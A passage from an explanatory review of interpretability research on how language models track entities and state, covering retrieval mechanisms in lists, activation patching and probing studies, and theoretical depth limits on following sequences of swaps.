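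A model may also delay a computation because the text so far doesn't specify what to compute. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, tested this by changing where the question appeared. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads at the last token formed a query for "fruit" and attended to the matching item. Disabling 79 of these heads cut accuracy to 22.5 percent on questions the model had otherwise answered correctly, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6 percent.

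Transferring these heads' queries had almost no effect when the question came first. The model instead checked each item as it read and stored the result at that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by adding the mark for a match to an item that satisfied neither request in their experiment. The model picked the marked item when the question came first but mostly ignored the mark when the question came last.

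The same model can thus evaluate facts early or late, depending on when it learns which ones matter. This fits the on-demand view well, but it limits what the box experiments can prove, because their texts always put the question last. If models treat boxes as they treat lists, a model told at the start that the question will be about Box 1 might well keep a running record of that box.

### Mental arithmetic at the last token

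To solve 42 + 20 − 15, a model could compute 62 as soon as it reads "20", store the result at that position and subtract 15 later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this when it has to answer immediately, without written steps.

They restricted the model in three stages. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the vector at each token with its average over many other sums with the same number in that place. The average keeps the number itself and general information about the task, but contains nothing about the other numbers in this particular sum. In the next two layers, the last token could read from all the others, while these could not read from each other. In the remaining layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone. (Every token could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, because removing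 this ruins the model's performance.)

Under these restrictions, only the last token can combine two of the numbers. Among the problems the full model solved, the restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of those of the form A + B + C and 94.4 percent of those of the form A + B − C.

The result shows that the model doesn't need intermediate results at earlier tokens, but the unrestricted model might still use them. In the two layers where information reaches the last token, Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads and keep 95.5 percent accuracy on A + B + C. Three of the remaining heads attend to the numbers, one head to each, and the pattern in the unrestricted model is very similar. This suggests that the unrestricted model hasn't already added the first two numbers, since it would then have little need to fetch them separately.

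The method fails when the text assigns the numbers to names. On short Python programs that assign numbers to a and b and print a + b, the full model was right 99.9 percent of the time, but the restricted model got only 0.1 percent of those cases right. On word problems about John's and Jane's cookies, it succeeded on at most 2 percent. The restrictions probably prevented the model from linking each number to its name, which requires earlier tokens to exchange information. This agrees with the results on boxes, where the model links objects to box numbers as it reads but doesn't combine the facts until the end.

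Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training explains the delay. Because a model receives feedback on its prediction at every token, it may use most of its capacity to predict the next token and have little left to compute results used only at later tokens.

### Chains of changes

The facts in a sum or a standard box text don't depend on each other, so a model can collect them all at once. But suppose Box 0 holds an apple and the text says "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1. Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2." No sentence mentions both the apple and Box 2, and searching the text for facts about Box 2 leads only to another box. The model has to resolve one move before it can interpret the other. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their texts name every object an operation affects, and that this may make step-by-step tracking unnecessary. They suggest this is the main reason their results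 differ from those for models trained on long series of permutations.

Repeated swaps raise the same problem. If R is swapped with S and then S with T, a model asked about Box T must trace its contents back to S and then to R, where the rabbit was, applying two rules in the right order. Oh and Demberg repeated their patching experiments with five boxes and a second swap, but that swap was only a distraction, and they leave multiple swaps to future work.

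Transformers can resolve such chains at the last token by using successive layers for successive steps. It is unclear whether general language models do this. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign of it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. The models did not use deeper layers for questions with more steps, and in arithmetic they used the numbers needed for later steps no deeper in the network than the other numbers.

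Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, reached a somewhat different result with stories about families. If Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, the model should conclude that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories had chains of two to ten such relations. In some of the larger models, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, and models generally used more layers to combine the information as the chains grew. Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, but it was clearer in models they had trained on the task. Training can produce stepwise processing. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models trained on chains of facts looked up the intermediate links layer by layer.

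Such models fit the on-demand view, since they also start working out the state when the question arrives, but they don't fit H4, in which the model combines all the changes in parallel. The evidence for H4 comes from tasks that require only this parallel combination.

### The larger model's success with returning objects

Llama-3.1-70B left out the re-introduced peach in only 1 percent of texts, while CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62 percent. If the tag suppressed the peach everywhere, both models would leave it out. Llama-3.1-70B does have the tag, since it still left out the second pill in 27 percent of texts, and erasing the tag usually restored the pill.

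Perhaps the 70B model takes the order of the two operations into account. Tang and colleagues consider this necessary for the task, and it would explain why erasing the tag rarely helped the smaller model. Or the new link between the peach and Box 0 may be strong enough to outweigh the tag, as it must be when an object moves. Texts in which a new object is put into a box and then removed could distinguish these explanations, since a model that ignored the order and in which the link outweighed the tag would wrongly keep the object in the box.

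There may also be a second removal mechanism. Most of the models that Tang and colleagues tested suppressed an object more strongly when the text removed it from the box in question than when the text removed it from another box. The researchers suspect a box-specific mechanism operates alongside the global tag but is usually too weak to override it. They have not found the attention heads that would implement it.

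## The view that models mix several mechanisms

Tang and colleagues suspect that models have both a global removal tag and a weaker one for each box. If so, models have two ways to do the same job, and these can give conflicting results. On the mixture view, this is normal, because a language model runs several mechanisms at once to find a fact in a text. How much each contributes depends on where the fact is in the text, what the question asks for and how long the text is.

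Ordinary texts can't test this view, because all the mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of texts for which each mechanism would lead to a different word after patching. They also used lists of 20 clauses, much longer than those in earlier work.

### Three ways to find the same answer

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?" The three mechanisms differ in what the model holds at the last token just before it retrieves the answer:

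- The *positional mechanism* holds the place of the relevant clause, here the fourth, and fetches the item in that place. This is retrieval by ordering ID.
- The *lexical mechanism* holds the name from the question, Tim, and fetches the item from the clause that contains this name.
- The *reflexive mechanism* holds a pointer to the answer itself and follows it to the word "tea" in the text.

The reflexive mechanism looks pointless, since a model that can already point to "tea" seems to have the answer. The reason for it becomes clear if the question is "Who loves tea?" For lexical retrieval, the vector at "Tim" would have to contain the information that Tim goes with tea. But the model processes "Tim" first, and attention only reads from earlier tokens, so nothing about tea can reach that vector. The model can get around this in three steps:

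1. When it reads "tea", it copies a pointer to "Tim" into the vector there.
2. At "tea" in the question, it finds the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. It passes the pointer to the last token, where attention follows it back to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

Retrieval by position would also work here, because the vector at "Tim" can contain the number 4 without any information about tea. The model needs the pointer only where positions are unreliable.

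### Making the mechanisms disagree

To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired texts like these:

| Text | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. If this vector holds a position ("second clause"), the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original text. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should find that word in the original text and answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

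The researchers patched the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the vector gathers this information in layers 16 to 18.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the counterfactual question, so the copied vector might already have held the word rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the counterfactual text with "cod", which does not occur in the original. If the vector held the word, the model should answer "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when the researchers patched one layer later, so it is able to answer with a word that is missing from the text.

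They also found that the reflexive mechanism first has to retrieve information from the text, whereas the lexical mechanism needs only the name in the question. In texts about boxes, they asked Gemma-2-2B what a given box contains, which requires a pointer because the text names the object before the box. Blocking attention from the box name in the question to the same name in the text in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 percent. When the question named the object and asked for the box, accuracy was still 90 percent after they blocked attention from the object in the question to every object and box in the text, in all layers.

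### The middle of the list

The positional mechanism determined Gemma-2-2B's answers almost alone when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of them. Many of the remaining answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Others matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions, but most of these came from clauses close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The model thus seems to represent a clause's position in the list only approximately.

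Which of the other two mechanisms takes over depends on what the question asks for. One set of texts has clauses such as "John performed rock music on the piano". The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for the person, who comes first in the clause, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it asks for the instrument, which comes last. Both contribute when the question asks for the kind of music. This pattern fits the explanation that the reflexive mechanism exists because a token can't attend to later tokens.

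The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two kinds of text, and tested two of them, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all ten kinds. Varying the wording from clause to clause ("is stored in", "ended up in") made no difference.

In lists of 3 to 20 clauses, retrieval by position worked well for the first and last clauses, but its share in the middle fell as the number of clauses rose. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-clause list, the results hardly changed, so the number of clauses matters more than the number of words, at least at these lengths. In probes, the vectors for the first and last clauses are easy to tell apart by position, but those for the middle clauses overlap, and they overlap more in longer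 lists, which may explain the decline.

These percentages show which mechanism determines the answer when researchers make them conflict, but not how much each contributes to an ordinary answer, where all three agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead patched the model so that the positional mechanism and one of the others pointed to the same clause, the model consistently gave the item from that clause. When they removed the word that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to, the model relied on position instead and often named a neighbouring item. A rough position and an exact name therefore seem to correct each other, which could be why models can answer questions about long lists at all.

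### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this account into a formula that predicts how the model divides its probability among the *n* items in the list. Let *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the item in clause *i* is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

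- The positional term is a bell curve centred on clause *i*_P, multiplied by a single weight. It raises the scores of the neighbouring clauses too.
- The lexical term adds a weight to clause *i*_L and nothing to any other clause. The weight depends on where in the list that clause is.
- The reflexive term does the same for clause *i*_R.

The width of the bell curve also depends on the place in the list:

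σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Suppose position points to clause 6, the name to clause 8 and the pointer to clause 14. With made-up weights, the bell curve might add 2.0 at clause 6 and 1.2 at clause 8, while the lexical term adds 3.0 at clause 8 and the reflexive term adds 1.0 at clause 14. Clause 8 then has the highest score, 4.2, ahead of clause 6 with 2.0 and clause 14 with 1.0. If the name pointed to clause 16, far from the bell curve, that clause would score only 3.0. In the real model, too, a lexical match counts for more when it is close to the clause that position points to. A reflexive match also weakens a nearby lexical match in the real model, an effect the formula leaves out.

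A list of 20 clauses has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R. The researchers ran 150 patches for each, averaged the model's probabilities, and fitted the weights to 70 percent of the combinations. They scored the predictions with *Jensen–Shannon similarity*, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the texts about musicians.

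| Terms in the formula | Question asks for person | Question asks for music | Question asks for instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| all three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| no lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| no reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| no positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| bell curve alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
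| exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. A formula that uses only exact position, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, less than the 0.5 for a uniform guess. The lexical term matters most when the question asks for the instrument, and the reflexive term when it asks for the person, which matches the patching results.

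The comparison with a uniform guess makes position look worse than it is, because the measure gives low scores to predictions that are too certain. If a model gives one clause a fifth of its probability, far more than any other clause, a prediction that puts all the probability on that clause scores only 0.39. The bell curve alone averages 0.76. In Qwen2.5-7B, exact position scores about the same as a uniform guess, and the bell curve alone scores between 0.77 and 0.87. The best evidence for a mixture is therefore the gap between the bell curve and the full formula, which is considerable but much smaller than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. The formula also predicts averages over many patches, so a high score doesn't mean it predicts individual answers equally well.

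### Filler text and other models

Because real texts seldom list 20 facts in a row, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses and tested Gemma-2-2B on texts about boxes. The mixture stayed much the same until the text was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the share of answers at or near the position rose slightly. The position also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

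The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts (the "lost in the middle" effect). If the lexical mechanism weakens where positional information is also imprecise, the model has no precise way to locate the right fact. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from one small model and one kind of text.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching with 22 models from eight families, using all ten kinds of text and lists of 20 clauses. Every model used all three mechanisms, but in very different proportions. In Qwen2.5-72B, 46 percent of answers followed position, 8 percent the name and 16 percent the pointer. In Gemma-4-2B, the figures were 17, 33 and 28 percent. Position had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that encode word positions the same way in every layer.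 In the nine models whose encoding varies between layers, either the name or the pointer did.

Between 7 and 43 percent of answers in these models fitted none of the three mechanisms. Some of these answers are probably near misses by the positional mechanism, as in Gemma-2-2B, but Enouen and Galhotra did not sort them by distance. Nearly half of the answers also fitted none of the three in two other models, in which other components replace most of the attention layers. Enouen and Galhotra leave open whether those two models have a mechanism that nobody has described yet.

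### Order and name in the same attention heads

If models combine an order with a name, both should be visible in the attention heads that find the answer, though some theory suggests that the two might need separate heads. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) defines a head as positional if it attends to the same positions regardless of how the words are arranged, and as symbolic if it follows the words to their new positions. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that no head can be both positional and symbolic.

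An attention head can use both order and lexical information. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues studied texts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box one of them is in. In Llama-3.1-8B, they picked out nine heads that attend to the right box at least 30 percent of the time. For each head, they measured how the query at the last token interacts with the boxes' keys. To isolate the part that depends on order, they took the average interaction for boxes whose place in the list matches the object in question and subtracted the average for boxes whose place doesn't. To isolate the lexical part, they compared the key of the right box with the key of the same box in a copy of the text that puts a different object there and asks about that object instead.

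In these heads, order took up two or three dimensions and object identity took up nine or ten. This seems reasonable, because places in a list can lie along a line or curve, while a model needs more directions to tell many objects apart. The researchers then swapped these parts, separately and together, between the keys of the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

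This is good evidence that one head can add up a match in order and a match in identity, much as the formula does, but it doesn't account for everything the heads do. In an example that Lee and colleagues break down box by box, part of the attention score belongs to neither order nor identity. The order part also favours one wrong box, and the identity part favours another. A researcher who looked only at the head's final attention pattern could easily miss such errors.

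### What the grid of entities and relations adds

In Dai and colleagues' grid, each city's vector encodes a person number and a relation number, which extends the positional mechanism from one dimension to two. The grid seems to be blurred in a similar way. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's vector across 10,000 points in the plane of the grid, the city's score was highest in its own cell and fell gradually with distance from the cell's centre.

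The relation number could just reflect word order. To test this, the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third person. A text might say where the first person was born and then where they live, but give these facts in the opposite order for the second person. The grid kept its shape, and directions learned from shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in unshuffled ones fairly well (R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). The number therefore depends mainly on when the text first introduced the relation.

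The grid also accurately shows which person has which attribute. On the texts about nurses and CEOs that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt had used to study gender bias, it identified the right person in 95 percent of the cases that fit the stereotype and 94 percent of those that went against it.

It is less clear how much models rely on the grid in ordinary use. Dai and colleagues asked their questions by example to rule out word matching. This is a sensible way to isolate the grid, but it assumes that models have another way to answer direct questions. The experiments show that models can use the grid when word matching is difficult. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how much models rely on each method when both are possible.

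### Two characters at one token

In the mechanisms described so far, each fact belongs to one place in the text. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can hold facts about two entities at once. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters and described each in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They tried to read every character's trait from the vectors at the full stops.

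An ordinary probe has one set of weights per trait, so it would miss a trait that the model encodes differently for the current character and an earlier one. Their *multi-slot probe* trains several classifiers at once, which they call slots, together with a router for each character that decides how much to rely on each slot at a given token. If slot *k* gives the traits the scores z_k and the router gives that slot the weight α_k, the prediction is

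p = softmax(Σ α_k z_k)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nobody told the probe what the slots should stand for.

The probe's accuracy in identifying traits, measured at every full stop over all characters described so far, was 30 percent with one slot, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four. Guessing would give about 7 percent. One slot specialised in the character being described, and another in the previous character. The traits of earlier characters were hard to read, except for those of the first. The weights of the two main slots were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" are different directions. Accuracy rose similarly from one slot to two in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B.

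Bogdan and Lindsey used patching to find out what Qwen3-32B uses each slot for. In one test, the list includes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave", and the question is who came after Alice. In a second text, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is David. They copied the activations at the sentences about Bob and David from the second text into the first. These sentences are identical in both texts, and only the character before them differs. The patch shifted the answer from Bob towards David, so the model uses the information about the previous character stored there.

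But for two simpler questions (whether anyone in the list is tall, and which character is tall), changing the activations at Bob's sentence had almost no effect on the answer, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from them. Changing the activations at Alice's own sentence did change the answer.

| Task | Slot for the current character | Slot for the previous character |
|---|---|---|
| say who came after Alice | used | used |
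| say whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits | used | used |
| say whether anyone is tall | used | not used |
| name the tall character | used | not used |

For the task about opposite traits, the researchers added a direction instead of copying activations. They added the direction for "the previous character was uncool" at the word "cool", and the model became more likely to report a conflict. Adding it to the input to the feed-forward layers had this effect, but adding it to the keys and values used by attention did not. The model therefore seems to compare the two characters while processing Bob's tokens and to store the result.

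A model that can't retrieve two facts from the same token should have trouble with a sentence like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where both facts are complete only at "food". Bogdan and Lindsey added a second sentence, "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and asked questions such as what Bob prepares. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when the four facts were in separate sentences, so the difficulty comes from two facts sharing a word.

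Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in the test, mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine their internals, but suggest that such models might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, match names and verbs that share a slot, or move one of the two facts to the next token. The limits that researchers find in open models may therefore not apply to the strongest models.

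### The reply from the tag view

Defenders of the tag view can accept nearly all of this. The positional mechanism works by ordering IDs, which are still tags even if they are imprecise. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that tags are points in a continuous space and that models confuse two pairs when their tags are close together. If a model has to fit 20 tags into a few dimensions, some will be close together, so its answers should spread over neighbouring clauses, as they do. On this reading, Gur-Arieh and colleagues refuted only the assumption that tags are exact.

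The other two mechanisms, the lexical and reflexive signals, could also count as tags, and Lee and colleagues describe them as tags that models use to bind items in the same group. The mixture is also quite regular. The same three mechanisms appear in all 22 models, and in the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, the balance among them shifts in the same way with the place in the list and the item in question. A formula with a few dozen weights describes this balance well, which would be unlikely if models used an arbitrary collection of tricks.

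But under the wider definition, tags need no longer be independent of content. Feng and Steinhardt's tags contain no information about what they link, whereas a lexical key contains the name itself. The claim that models have variables still holds, because matching by name meets the definition of a variable just as matching by number does. The lexical mechanism has a slot that can hold Ann, Tim or any other name, and the model uses any name in the same way, by looking for the clause that contains it.

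Keys based on order and keys based on names should fail on different texts. A model that relies on order should confuse entities in neighbouring clauses, even if their names are very different. If it relies on names, it should confuse entities with similar names, even if they are far apart in the text, and it can't distinguish two that share a name, such as the pills in two boxes.

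## When a state is updated step by step

Models trained on Othello or Sudoku have the current position available after every move, whereas pretrained models given texts about boxes seem to collect the facts only at the end. These experiments differ in task, training and the wording of the texts, so any of these could be the reason. There is also a theoretical limit on how many steps a transformer can carry out in a row when each step needs the result of the one before.

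### How depth limits the number of steps

As with Othello moves, each update that builds on the previous one needs at least one more layer, so a model that followed a list of swaps this way would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, discuss a text that swaps five balls again and again and then asks where one of them ends up. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer this correctly for every possible list of swaps, given three assumptions:

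- The lists can be arbitrarily long.
- The model stores its numbers with limited precision, so that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- Circuits of constant depth can't solve every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can. This is the widely held conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

Earlier work had established the limit for transformers. Merrill and colleagues proved that it also holds for common state-space models such as Mamba, even though these models pass a running vector from token to token. A traditional recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear update at every token, needs only one layer for the task.

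The result doesn't rule out any particular length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For *n* steps, a transformer needs no more than

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, apparently without the rounding.) Real models fail much sooner. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, dropped sharply after just two updates. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training on ordinary text may never find them.

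Training on the task itself comes closer to the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects and measured how many steps each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. The depth *d* needed for *n* steps was roughly

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

so doubling the number of steps costs about five more layers. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model instead gained only about seven steps.

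Training may also miss a shallow solution. Merrill and colleagues tested an easier problem that constant-depth circuits can solve, but their transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. They do not determine whether transformers can't express the shallow solution or just have trouble learning it.

### Four swaps by hand

Take three objects, A, B and C, in places 1, 2 and 3.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards | Number of swaps so far |
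|---|---|---|---|
| start | | A B C | even |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C | odd |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A | even |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | A C B | odd |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | C A B | even |

Reading down the table is the *sequential algorithm*. Each row needs the one above it, so four swaps take four steps.

The *associative algorithm* combines the swaps in pairs. Whatever the starting order, swaps 1 and 2 together move every object one place to the left and the first object to the end. Swaps 3 and 4 together happen to do the same. A solver can work out both pairs at once, since neither depends on the other, and then combine them: two shifts to the left turn A B C into C A B. This takes two rounds instead of four, and 100 swaps would take seven. In a transformer, each round can be a layer:

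vector at step *t* after layer *l* = combined effect of steps *t* − 2^*l* + 1 to *t*

After one layer, the vector at swap 4 holds the combined effect of swaps 3 and 4. After two layers, it holds the combined effect of all four swaps. Until the model reaches the answer, the vector contains changes to the state rather than earlier states.

The *parity-associative algorithm* first finds the *parity* of the swaps, which is whether their number is even or odd. Three of the six possible orders (A B C, B C A and C A B) take an even number of swaps to reach and the other three take an odd number, so knowing that there were four swaps rules out half of the orders. A model can find the parity in a few layers for a text of any length, because the order of the swaps doesn't affect their count. It then uses the associative method to choose among the remaining orders.

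With three objects, a model could solve the whole problem in a constant number of layers. It only needs to compute the parity and how far the objects have shifted round, and it can do both by counting. If the conjecture holds, no constant number of layers is enough for five objects.

### Telling the algorithms apart

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which of these algorithms models learn. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the objects' current order after every rearrangement.

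To follow information through the layers, they ran the model on two sequences that differ only in the first step. They then copied the activations for the beginning of the correct sequence into the altered one, at one layer, and checked whether this restored the correct final answer. It should do so only if the copied part includes the token that carries the first step's effect towards the end. For a sequence of eight steps, the algorithms make these predictions:

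| Algorithm | Token that carries the first step's effect after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | Share of states a probe can read | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows by a fixed amount per layer | improves with the state probe, or not at all |
| fully parallel | jumps to 8 within a fixed number of layers | complete after that number of layers | complete after that number of layers |
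| associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | doubles with each layer | improves with the state probe, or not at all |
| parity-associative | jumps to 8 for the parity; 1, 2, 4, 8 for the rest | doubles with each layer | complete after a few layers |

For both three and five objects, some trained models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Patching and probing always gave the same classification. In the parity-associative models, patching the beginning of the sequence at a middle layer produced a partly correct answer with the wrong parity. For three objects, a probe on an early layer of these models gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the parity left three possible orders.

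The attention heads are also consistent with this account. In a parity-associative model for three objects, one head in an early layer attended more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative model did so at more than 4 percent of the lengths.

Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which is unsurprising because a model with 12 layers could not make 100 updates in a row. A more informative result is that no model used the fully parallel solution for three objects, although one exists. They also caution that a model can match one of these patterns and still differ in detail from the corresponding algorithm.

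These trained models have the right state at every step, as the maintained-state view requires, but they don't get it by updating the previous state. In the box experiments, Tang and colleagues looked for a box's earlier states in the earlier layers at the last token and didn't find them. Only the sequential algorithm would put them there. With the associative algorithm, the early layers at that token would contain the combined effect of the most recent operations. The result is therefore evidence against sequential updating, but it doesn't rule out the associative algorithm.

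### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Two copies of the same model can learn different algorithms just because they were trained on the same data in a different order. Which algorithm a model learns depends more on the type of model and its starting weights than on its size. About half of the GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and about half learned the parity-associative one, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

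Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models first trained to predict only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models. Models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents, where some items tend to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random items made no difference.

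Associative models generally learned faster than parity-associative models and coped better with sequences longer than those in training. In a test with gradually increasing lengths, models that had learned sequences of 25 steps could handle 50 steps only if they used the associative algorithm. Parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences that were too long for them to get the order right. A shortcut that works early in training can thus leave a model with a less reliable method.

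### Running states in models without such training

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found some evidence that pretrained models keep a running state without being trained on the task. They asked models to count long rows of identical items. Each item adds one to the total, but the total isn't written anywhere in the text, so the model can't look it up.

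In open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items of a row with those from a row of a different length, then added more items. The model's answer often continued from the other row's total, though the edit should have had little effect if the model counted all the items afresh at the end. The answer exactly matched a count continued from that total in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b and 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b. Control edits changed nothing. The activations at the latest items therefore seem to carry a running total.

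They used the same method on gemma-4-26b with texts describing two object swaps. They replaced the activations at the second swap with those from a text with a different first swap. The locations the model reported shifted towards those in the other text in 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent after a sham edit. The model still described the first swap correctly every time. The activations at the second swap seem to contain part of the result of the first swap as well as a record of the second. However, the ranges overlap, the result comes from one model, and that model could not reliably track three or more swaps when it had to answer immediately.

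A forum post, *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, reports similarly mixed results in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read records of login attempts that never stated whether the user was logged in or locked out. When the state depended on the order of events, a linear probe identified it 80.8 percent of the time, while a method that ignored order could reach at most 60.4 percent. The probe could not distinguish two failed attempts from three, the number that locks the account. Most of the states it identified well depend on one recent event, such as logging out, so they don't require a chain of updates. The post also tested only whether the state can be decoded, not whether the model uses it.

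### Explanations for the difference

Training on the task is enough to produce a state at every step, but these results suggest that it isn't always necessary. Li and colleagues also trained their models to output the state after every step, so it is unclear whether practice on the task or having to output each state explains their result.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the wording of the box texts, which name the objects that each operation affects. Theoretical work by Merrill and colleagues supports this. They note that Kim and Schuster's box format doesn't belong to the hard class of problems, while a story in which five people trade coins does. After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1 whatever happened earlier, so the last sentence that moves it determines its location, but after "Alice and Carl trade coins", a coin's location depends on who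 held it before. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because each move in the Sudoku experiments names its row, column and digit, and the model still represents the current grid after every move.

The position of the question probably matters here too, as it did in the list experiments. When the question comes at the end of a text about boxes, nothing before it indicates which box it will be about.

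A more general explanation is that models represent only what they need for their goal. Tang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the missing box states, citing work on a planning task in which an agent moves along a row of containers, picking up objects and putting them down until everything is in the right place. The researchers who did that work fine-tuned several models to write such plans and trained probes on the models' activations as they wrote. The scores below are for Llama-2-13B. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

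| What the probe reads | Two examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| where the agent is | 17 | 98 |
| direction of the next object to handle | 18 | 92 |
| which object to handle next | 12 | 80 |
| names of the containers | 21 | 18 |
| current contents of all containers | 4 | 8 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at planning, and its activations came to encode the information needed for the next action but hardly any of the full state. Probes could still read an object's location almost perfectly (a score of 96) from the tokens that mention the object. These results agree with the on-demand view.

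The researchers also changed the task so that colours mattered. The probes could then partly recover which colours a nearby object did not have, scoring 38 instead of 0. The model needs this information to decide whether it may paint the object. The score for the colours themselves stayed close to zero. Adding random moves to the training plans did not produce a fuller representation of the state either.

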